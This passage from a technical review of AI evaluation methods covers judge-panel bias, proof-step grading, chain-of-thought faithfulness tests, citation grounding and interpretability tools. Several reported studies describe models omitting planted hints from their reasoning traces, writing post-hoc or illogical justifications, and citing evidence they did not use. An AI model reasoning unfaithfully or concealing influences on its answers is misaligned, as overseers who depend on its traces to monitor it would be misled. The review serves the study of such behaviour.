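| Textbook | 2.2% | Below zero | – |
| Competition | 28.3% | 26% | 15% to 36% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 46% | 35% to 59% |

The intervals use a formula from Lee and colleagues and reflect only the uncertainty in the panel's two error rates. On competition problems, the flagged share could be too high or too low. On textbook problems, the correction gives an impossible result because it assumes the panel wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions, when it flagged only 2.2% of all solutions. The panel's error rates must depend on the problems, and the experts labelled no textbook solutions.

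The 61% and 17% are probably also too high for ordinary hard problems, because the researchers chose extra solutions that the first judge had flagged. This raises both the share of shortcuts caught and the share of clean solutions flagged. They avoid this bias with a second calculation based on the first judge's flags. In physics, the experts confirmed 53.6% of the solutions the judge had flagged and found shortcuts in 16.7% of those it had passed. The judge flagged about 13% of all the physics solutions by the same three models, so the estimated true share is 0.13 × 0.536 + 0.87 × 0.167, or about 22%. The judge therefore undercounted even though the estimated share was below 30%. The estimates for mathematics and chemistry also rose.

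It is therefore reasonable to call the rates lower bounds for those three models on hard problems, but not to call all the reported rates lower bounds. The experts labelled no solutions by the other eight models. All three judges vote on those, and two votes out of three are easier to get than two out of two, so the panel probably detects more shortcuts but also wrongly flags more solutions. The difference in voting also affects the lowest rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 8.2%, because that model is on the panel and had only two judges. Among models with three judges, the lowest rate is Kimi K3's 11.0%.

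Comparing models is riskier than scoring one. Suppose that 30% of the solutions from each of two models are shortcuts, but one model writes so smoothly that the panel catches only 45% of its shortcuts instead of 61%. The panel would flag about 25% of that model's solutions. Correcting this figure with the usual rates, 61% for catching shortcuts and 17% for wrongly flagging sound solutions, gives 19%. The model would seem to use far fewer shortcuts than the other, even though both use them equally often.

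Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure in real data. He measures a judge's quality by *c* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. A correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's errors separately for each model before comparing the models. For the panel in the shortcut study, *c* − *f* is 0.44.

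### Judges that have the old answer key

A judge model can also make systematic errors because of what the evaluator shows it. When Zhang and Li tested agents on edited data files, they gave a judge the question, the original answer key, a shortened record of the agent's analysis and the agent's answer. They did not tell it that the data might have changed. The judge scored each run from 0 to 10.

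After a flip, a good judge should prefer an agent that follows the new data. Zhang and Li paired runs on flipped data, one where the agent followed the flip and one where it didn't, and calculated the fraction of pairs in which the judge scored the first run higher, counting ties as half. This fraction would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for one that ignored the difference.

| Judge | Standard instructions | With the added instruction |
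|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.10 | 0.73 |

With the standard instructions, both judges nearly always preferred the agent that ignored the new data. They did little better than the benchmark's scoring rule (0.11), which only compares the answer with the key. Under the added instruction, matching the key was not enough, and an answer had to score low if the agent's analysis did not support it.

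After the cells needed for the question about deep tooth decay were withdrawn, three agents reported them missing, then gave the original answer from general knowledge. Opus 5.5 gave each agent 7 out of 10 with the standard instructions and 3 out of 10 with the added instruction.

The judges acted reasonably, since they had a key marked as correct and no reason to doubt it. In ordinary use the key is usually correct, but the data do not always support it, as with the four BAISBench questions that Zhang and Li dropped. On those questions, a judge with standard instructions would probably have penalized an agent for reporting what the data showed. An evaluator can avoid this problem by recalculating the key for each version of the data, or by grading the analysis without a key.

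The two judges' scores also had a correlation of 0.91, although the judges came from different companies. Both made the same mistake because they had the same misleading key. Agreement between judges is therefore not enough to show that they are right, so an evaluator also has to test them on solutions whose correct grade is known.

### Grading each step of a proof

In mathematics, a grader can check a solution line by line. *IneqMath*, a benchmark introduced in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), turns inequality proofs into problems with a short final answer, then uses one judge for the answer and four for the steps. Suppose the problem is to find the largest number *C* such that *a* + 1/*a* ≥ *C* for every positive *a*. The answer is 2, and the judges look for different faults in the reasoning:

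- **Toy cases:** The solver tries *a* = ½, 1 and 2, gets 2.5, 2 and 2.5, and concludes that the minimum is 2.
- **Logical gaps:** The solver states that the minimum is at *a* = 1 without showing why.
- **Approximation:** The solver replaces an exact value with a rounded one, such as √2 with 1.414, where the proof needs the exact value.
- **Calculation:** The solver makes an arithmetic mistake.

A sound solution starts from (*a* − 1)² ≥ 0, rearranges it to *a*² + 1 ≥ 2*a*, and divides by *a*. All five judges agreed closely with human labels. According to Ren and colleagues, the best models' accuracy on IneqMath drops substantially when every step has to pass.

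Evaluators should check a proof's steps to learn whether it is valid, but this will not show whether the solver used the intended ability. A model can find a root by trying numbers and narrowing the range without making a mistake, yet never do the algebra the problem was meant to test. A clean solution can also contain a harmless slip. Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on 226 solutions with correct answers. It passed 14.7% of the shortcuts and found faults in 53.0% of the clean solutions.

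### Rules for coloured grids

Beger and colleagues graded the rules that solvers stated for the coloured-grid puzzles described at the start, which come from a benchmark called ConceptARC. They put the rules into three classes:

- *Intended* rules use the idea that the puzzle's designer had in mind.
- *Unintended* rules fit all the examples but use some other pattern.
- *Incorrect* rules do not fit the examples.

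In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. The rule fitted the examples only because of how the researchers had encoded the colours, so they classed it as unintended.

One team member classified each rule, a second reviewed the classification, and the team discussed any disagreements. In a separate check, four people independently classified 192 rules, and any two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. The table shows the rules that came with correct grids. The models received the grids as text, and the people saw them as images.

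| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 68.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Python | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Python | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 is about 4 points more accurate than people. Counting only correct grids with an intended rule, o3 scores 53% (0.771 × 0.684), and people score between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of their unclear rules were intended. The comparison is not quite fair, since people might also have found numerical patterns if they had received the grids as numbers. Beger and colleagues accept this, but point out that others had used high scores on such text versions as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

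The published percentages also imply that o3 produced a correct grid about 97% of the time when it stated an intended rule, but only 61% when it stated an unintended one. Both kinds of rule fitted the examples, but the unintended ones often failed on the new grid. Part of the difference may arise because o3 fell back on unintended rules in harder puzzles.

When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy understated Gemini 2.5 Pro's grasp of the rules even more than o3's. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but produced a correct grid for only 5.8%. The researchers saw signs in about three-quarters of its solutions that it had misread the image, for example by getting the grid size wrong. Grading only the grids would have made these visual errors look like failures to find the rule.

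Grades can vary between runs, so a single grade describes that run better than it describes the model. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, the rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* also used ConceptARC, with a judge model that scored only the reasoning trace. In 38% of 480 evaluations, either a correct answer followed flawed reasoning or a wrong answer followed sound reasoning. The abstract does not give separate figures for the two.

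An evaluator can ask the model to apply the rule several times instead of grading the rule itself. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, compared with three in the original puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models they tested, solved at least one grid in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. An evaluator who used only one grid per puzzle would have credited the model with many rules it could not apply reliably.

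This method needs no judge, but it cannot distinguish a wrong rule from a mistake in applying the right one. A model that inferred the right rule and copied each grid correctly 95% of the time would get all ten right in only about 60% of puzzles (0.95¹⁰). To check that the puzzles were fair, Mondorf and colleagues reviewed each one by hand, and in 68.88% of them at least one model solved all ten grids.

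### Findings in medical images

When a model answers questions about medical images, the grader has to check whether the findings the model reports are in the image. In 2024, Jin and colleagues had clinicians grade the reasons GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, gave for its answers to such questions. They found flawed reasons behind some of its correct answers.

von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, graded seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 180 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Each model gave a diagnosis once from the image alone and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The second time, it also had to name the finding that led to the diagnosis. Two radiologists then judged two things:

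- whether the finding was plausible for the diagnosis, even if it was not in the image
- whether the answer contained a hallucination, meaning a finding that was not there or a mistake about the body part or type of scan

Gemini 2.0 did best on both. The radiologists judged 95.6% of its findings plausible, but 51.7% of its answers contained a hallucination, and only 29.2% of its diagnoses were correct. A grader who read its explanations without seeing the images would have had little reason to object to most of them.

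Across all seven models, 849 of the 1,260 answers given with patient information contained a hallucination. The radiologists judged 885 of 1,260 findings plausible. These should be the same 1,260 answers, because only the prompt with patient information asked for a finding. If so, the two grades conflicted on at least 474 answers (849 + 885 − 1,260), or 38%, which had both a plausible finding and a hallucination.

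These models are old, and current ones may have much lower rates. The totals also combine correct and incorrect diagnoses. To measure how often a model is right for the wrong reasons, an evaluator would have to report the grades for correct diagnoses separately.

For the earlier chest X-ray question, a radiologist could record what the image shows without seeing the model's answer. A second grader could then compare the model's stated findings with that record and check whether those findings rule out the other options. A model that correctly answers "pneumonia" but describes a patch in the left lung, when the patch is in the right, would get credit for its answer but not for its reasoning.

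## Checking whether stated reasons and citations match what the model used

A model's explanation can pass every check a grader makes and still not describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" and writes that the lower right lung is white, and a radiologist confirms that it is. The model may still have based its answer on the scanner mark and then written what a doctor would expect to read. Models can even write fluent descriptions of images they never received.

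*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated reason or citation matches what produced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which says that a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is, and from correctness, which is whether the explanation is true and supports the answer.

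| Explanation for "pneumonia" | What the answer depended on | Plausible | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a white patch in the right lung (there is) | The patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There is a white patch in the right lung (there is) | The scanner mark | Yes | Yes | No |
| There is a white patch in the left lung (there is not) | The scanner mark | Yes | No | No |
| This scanner's mark often appears with pneumonia | The scanner mark | No | No | Yes |

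A grader who reads the explanation and looks at the X-ray can judge whether the explanation is plausible and correct, but not whether it is faithful. Researchers often overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reviewed 42 recent medical AI papers that used chains of thought, another name for reasoning traces, and found that 16 (38%) treated the traces as a way to interpret the model.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes two ways a trace can be unfaithful. In post-hoc reasoning, the model reaches an answer first and then writes steps to justify it. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer.

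### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the evaluator gives the model a reason for its answer and checks whether the trace mentions it:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model changes its answer to C.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

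The hint points to a wrong option because a model might have reached the right one without a hint. The test therefore shows whether reasoning traces mention a cue that led to a wrong answer. The evaluator has to infer that traces might also omit a cue that led to a correct one.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that cues such as suggested answers changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 open models, released up to early 2026, on 498 questions. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

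The rate also depended on the hint and the grading method. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a second method, which searched the traces for keywords and sent those with no matches to a panel of three judge models.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (second method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
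| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. That probably explains most of the gap in the second row. The wording of the hints also affects the rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. We therefore can't assume that a rate from one hint test applies to another cue.

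Some of the answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint. A sixth kind of hint, which only moved the target option to the first position, led to 186 changes in 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If chance also accounted for 186 of the 650 changes under the first hint in the table, there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the acknowledgment rate among the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Running the original question twice would give a better estimate of how many answers change by chance.

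How often a model appears to acknowledge a hint also depends on which text the evaluator reads. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its final answers. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, so an outside evaluator may see only the final answers, where models mention the hint less often.

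### When a missing hint is an omission

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts at once, so any short account of it has to leave things out.

They sampled 128 traces per question from three small models and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces. They take the rise as a sign that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of traces even if mentions are rare. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would have an 89% chance of including at least one mention (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A person who read a single trace would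 still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For the other two models, the chance stayed below 50%, and with hints in metadata or visual marks, extra traces made little difference.

Their other evidence is stronger. They took traces that did not mention the hint and replaced each one with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so in those cases the trace had contributed to the answer. A hint can influence the answer through a trace that never mentions it. For example, a model told that a professor favours C might write down only the facts that support C and then choose C because of them.

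The objection shows that a trace can contribute to the model's answer even if it doesn't mention a hint. But the objection doesn't help an evaluator find out whether the model used a shortcut, because the trace in this example omits why the model chose the facts it did.

### Editing the trace

Evaluators can test whether a reasoning trace contributes to an answer by changing the trace. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with a 175-billion-parameter model. They cut traces short, inserted mistakes into them, reworded them, or replaced them with dots.

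The model's answer to one question depended on a step written in its reasoning trace. In the question, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model had to find the share of all people who have at least four. It correctly multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

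Shortening the reasoning trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The low rate on the science questions suggests that the model had its answer before it wrote the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues note that such reasoning can still be faithful, since a person who decides first may give their real reasons afterwards.

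Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure the effect of each step. They stop the trace right after a step and record the probability that the model gives to its eventual answer, then slightly change the numbers in that step and record the probability again. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is the average size of the two differences:

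score = ½ (|difference with earlier steps intact| + |difference with earlier steps changed|)

Suppose changing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 96% to 95% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 20% when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.01 + 0.20), or 0.105. The second comparison is needed because the earlier steps may be enough to produce the answer on their own, which would hide the effect of the changed step in the first comparison.

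Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy.

"Decorative" may be too harsh a word for some of these steps. A check that finds no error is useful even though it changes nothing. A step that sets up an equation may matter only later, but the score measures the model's answer right after that step. The test that removes half the steps partly addresses this problem, although the remaining steps may include the one that states the result.

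A reasoning trace can also help a model without being meaningful. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 experiment in which Kambhampati's group replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not drop. This fits his view that models retrieve answers approximately. So if editing a trace changes the answer, that shows the text influenced the answer, but not that it describes how the model computed it.

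### Asking the question in reverse

Planted hints and edited traces are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions by asking each question in both directions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?"

Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and in one of them it explained that India is in the northern hemisphere. They also asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. The correct answer is yes, for the same reason, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

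The first answer was correct and came with a sound explanation. Only the reversed question showed that the model tended to answer "no" and could argue for that answer to either question.

The researchers tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, plus one without chat training, on 4,834 such pairs. They flagged a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. The share of pairs flagged was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

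Reversing a question might also change which facts a model recalls. In a typical model, 52% of the flagged pairs (the median) involved only inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for one film, so differences in recall could explain those pairs. Differences in recall can't explain the 18% in which the model used the same facts but changed its argument. The test also misses a model that is biased but happens to be consistent, so a low rate of flagged pairs doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is faithful.

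### Whether hard problems make traces more informative

The evaluation organization METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that a reasoning trace can be useful for monitoring even if it omits some influences on the answer. METR compares the trace to a scratchpad. A person can add 2 and 3 without writing anything down, and may give any explanation afterwards. But they need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and the working on that paper is informative. Similarly, a model that cannot solve a problem without its trace should have to put the important steps there.

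The results from 2023 fit this argument. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on the algebra problems, where traces mattered most. The model scored 96% with or without it on the easiest science questions, where traces mattered least.

Jia and Mu (2026) tested the argument directly in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they put an error into one step of its reasoning trace, removed everything after it and made the model continue from there. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

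| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| General knowledge | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma, the questions get harder from top to bottom. Different kinds of error don't fully explain the pattern. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in both sets of problems, Gemma went wrong on 3.9% of the school mathematics problems and 64.5% of the harder arithmetic ones. But some of the labels were unreliable. In a random sample that people checked, the rate on hard reasoning was 24%, not 44%, still higher than for general knowledge (15%) and school mathematics (0%).

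The DeepSeek model, which learned from a reasoning model, does not follow the pattern. It may have noticed and corrected more of the errors. A model has to use a step to correct it, but this measure counts a corrected error the same as an ignored one. A model may also follow an error on a hard problem because it cannot recognize the error. All three models are small, so the results may not apply to today's leading models.

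The main evidence against the argument comes from problems in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students. Arcuschin and colleagues searched correct solutions for clearly illogical steps that the model presented as sound. One problem was to find the positive whole numbers *n* for which 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for *n* = 2, found that it failed, and claimed that careful examination ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. Its answer, *n* = 1, was correct. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

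Reasoning models took such jumps less often than ordinary models from the same developers, but still took some. The jumps also appeared on the 2024 exam, which was released after the models' training data ended, so memory of published solutions is unlikely to explain them all.

These findings are compatible because an answer can be hard to derive but easy to guess. A model that can guess that *n* = 1 from a few trials doesn't need the derivation, which may be beyond it. A model needs its trace when it has no other way to reach the answer, so the scratchpad argument applies best to items whose answers are hard to guess or recall. Even in the Putnam example, the trace was useful, because a careful reader could see that the proof was missing.

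### Citations that have to be right

A citation is easier to check than a line of reasoning because it points to a particular place. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents averaging 41 pages. The model must answer each question and draw a box around each region of a page that supports the answer.

To find out which regions mattered, the researchers masked them one at a time and asked a strong model the question again. If it failed, they marked the region as crucial. A response earns credit under the joint score only if it meets both of these conditions:

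- A judge model gives the answer at least 4 out of 5.
- The judge gives the cited regions at least 4 out of 5 for supporting the answer, or the boxes match at least 60% of the crucial regions.

| Model | Answer score | Joint score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 | 35.2 |
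| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 68.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest joint score of the 20 models. GPT-5.4 had the best answers but was 17 points behind on the joint score.

The gap is only roughly the share of correct answers with bad citations, because the answer score is an average grade while the joint score is a share of questions. If a model got 3 out of 5 for every answer, its answer score would be 60 and its joint score zero, however good its citations were. But the gaps are too large, and vary too much between models with similar answer scores, for this scoring difference to be the main cause. Untidy boxes accounted for only 1% to 5% of failures, while citations of the wrong page or the wrong part of a page accounted for 35% to 52%. In the other failures, the answer was wrong.

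A model that gives a bad citation may still have used the right passage. Ma and colleagues removed every question that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without the documents, so Qwen3.6-Plus probably had to read the documents to get an answer score of 85.9. It may have found the right passage but reported its location poorly.

A model can also cite a passage that supports its answer without having used that passage to reach it. Suppose the question is when a company was founded, and page 12 of its annual report gives 1998. One model reads page 12 and answers 1998. Another remembers the year from its training, searches the report for "1998" and cites page 12. Both get full marks, and anyone who checks the citation will find that it supports the answer. Asking for the citation before the answer would not solve this, because the second model could remember the year before it writes anything. The evaluator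 could change the year on page 12 to 2003 and see whether the model still answers 1998.

### Opening a record without depending on it

A log of what an agent opened is better evidence than a citation, because the agent's tools produce the log automatically. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) uses such logs to grade agents that look for faults in databases. In one task, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table upstream supplies the previous day's exchange rates. The evidence consists of that table and the two tables between it and the dashboard. An agent that names the exchange-rate table gets credit for a grounded answer only if it opened at least half of the evidence.

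Seven commercial models named the right cause in 48% of runs on average. For about 18% of those correct answers, the models had opened less than half the evidence. All 75 of these unsupported answers came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error message, which may have revealed the cause. In a smaller experiment with GPT-5-mini, the researchers withheld the logs and replaced the problem description with a vague one. Unsupported correct answers fell from 15% of runs to none, but overall accuracy also fell, from 35% to 10%.

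An agent can open a table without using its contents. To test for this, Kwok and colleagues reran tasks and, the first time the agent opened each piece of evidence, replaced the contents with a notice that access was restricted. The log still recorded that the agent had opened the item.

They tried this on 55 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 17 of them, the agent had originally given a correct answer after opening enough of the evidence. With the evidence masked, it changed its answer in only 2 of the 17 (12%). It changed none of the 3 correct answers it had given without opening enough evidence.

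The other 15 answers may still have used the evidence, since the masking did not remove every alternative source and the agent may have found the same information elsewhere. Kwok and colleagues also point out that they used one model of middling ability and did not repeat the unmasked runs, so ordinary variation could account for even the two changes. With only 17 cases, the 95% interval for the share of answers that changed runs from about 1% to 36%. Kwok and colleagues conclude that their measure shows whether an agent covered the evidence, not whether its answer depended on it.

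### Using traces and citations in an audit

Arcuschin and colleagues consider traces more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. If a trace contains an invalid step, or a cited page does not support the answer, a reviewer has found a specific fault without knowing what happened inside the model. Citations also save time, because a reviewer can check one region of a 41-page document instead of reading it all.

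A trace with no sign of a shortcut is weaker evidence than a trace that shows one. Suppose a model uses a shortcut for 20 of every 100 answers, and the shortcut never appears in a trace unless the model used it. If it appears in 75% of the traces for those 20 answers, 15 cases will be visible. The other 5 will be among the 85 traces that look clean, so the model used the shortcut in about 6% of clean-looking traces. If it appears in only 25%, the model used the shortcut in 15 of 95 clean-looking traces, or about 16%.

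Hint tests measure how often a model discloses that it used a planted cue. That rate varies widely between cues, and the shortcut that matters may be one nobody thought to plant, so the evaluator rarely knows which rate applies. To claim that a model used the evidence, an evaluator still has to change the evidence and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

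## Looking for the evidence inside the model

The tests described so far examine only a model's inputs and outputs. To learn whether an answer depended on a cue, an evaluator has to guess the cue, change it and run the model again. An evaluator who can also examine the calculations inside the model may need only one run to find a likely cue or step.

Today's AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The *weights* are numbers the network learned in training, and they stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the intermediate results it calculates for a particular input.

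### Heat maps of the input

A heat map highlights the parts of an input that influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the score for an answer would change if one input value changed slightly. For an input *x* and a score *S*, the map is:

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S* / ∂*x*

Suppose a toy model calculates its pneumonia score from two brightness values, one for the white patch in the lung and one for the scanner mark:

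*S* = 0.5 × patch + 3 × mark

The gradient is 0.5 for the patch and 3 for the mark, so the mark would be six times as bright on the map. A real network has no formula this simple, but software can calculate the gradient for every pixel at once.

Heat maps have helped expose shortcuts, including the copyright tag in the horse photographs and the left-right markers on chest X-rays. Researchers confirmed both shortcuts by editing the images.

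A gradient describes only small changes, so it can miss evidence when either of two features is enough to produce the answer. Suppose the score is patch + mark but cannot exceed 1, and both values are 1. Changing either one slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and the map is blank. A method called integrated gradients reduces this problem by adding up the gradients as the image fades in from black, and here it would give the patch and the mark half the credit each.

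A convincing map may also reveal little about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, starting at the output and working back. This destroyed what the classifier had learned, so any map that explained its answers should have changed. The table shows the results for several kinds of map.

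| Method | How it works | Map after the weights were randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | As above | Changed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at a late layer of the network | Changed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Discards negative values while calculating the gradient | Did not change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the previous two maps together | Did not change |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients as the image fades in | Positive and negative values were scrambled, but the outline of a bird in the photograph remained visible |

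In another check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognize it. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. A map might therefore outline the patch in a lung because the patch has clear edges, whether or not the diagnosis depended on it.

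*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports a similar weakness in layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used to make the horse heat maps. The heat maps alone therefore could not have established that the tag was a shortcut.

For models that take both text and images, researchers sometimes measure attention, the weight the model gives each part of its input as it writes. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that when a medical model classified skin photographs directly, only 2.85% of its attention went to the image, and concludes that the model largely ignored it. That conclusion may be too strong, because the model could have copied information from the image to other positions before it began to write, and a little attention may be enough if it falls on the relevant part of the image.

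### Replacing activations

An evaluator can test whether an activation affects the answer by changing that activation. In activation patching, researchers overwrite some of the activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

*PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. In the first two, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and one word with the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change it. If the answer stays at "Rome", the information that matters is somewhere else.

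The same method could separate evidence from a shortcut. Suppose a toy X-ray model has two internal numbers, one that responds to the white patch and one that responds to the scanner's square mark. The model adds the patch number to four times the mark number and answers "pneumonia" if the total is above 2.

| Run | Patch number | Mark number | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray with a patch and a square | 1 | 1 | 5 | Pneumonia |
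| Healthy X-ray with no square | 0 | 0 | 0 | None of these |
| Healthy X-ray, patch number copied from the first run | 1 | 0 | 1 | None of these |
| Healthy X-ray, mark number copied from the first run | 0 | 1 | 4 | Pneumonia |

Only copying the mark number makes the diagnosis appear in the other run. Copying in the other direction, into the first run, shows which number the original answer depended on. If the evaluator sets the mark number to 0 there, the total falls to 1 and the diagnosis disappears, but if they set the patch number to 0 instead, the total is 4 and the diagnosis stays.

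In a real network, nobody has labelled the activations, and a single activation may mix several kinds of information. Researchers therefore have to try many layers and positions, then work out what the important activations represent.

### Tracing the steps to an answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, developed a way to find likely steps before testing them. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024:

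1. They trained a more interpretable model to imitate it. This replacement has 30 million *features*, many of which respond to a recognizable idea, such as Texas or a sum that ends in 5.
2. For a single prompt, they traced how the features influenced one another and the answer. They removed the minor connections and grouped related features by hand.
3. They suppressed or added features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the diagram predicted.

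The diagram describes the imitation, so the last step is needed to show that the original model works the same way.

In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The diagram contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, so its answer did depend on the intermediate step. Changing the city in the question would not have shown this, because a model that had memorized which capital goes with each city would also switch to Sacramento if the question mentioned Oakland.

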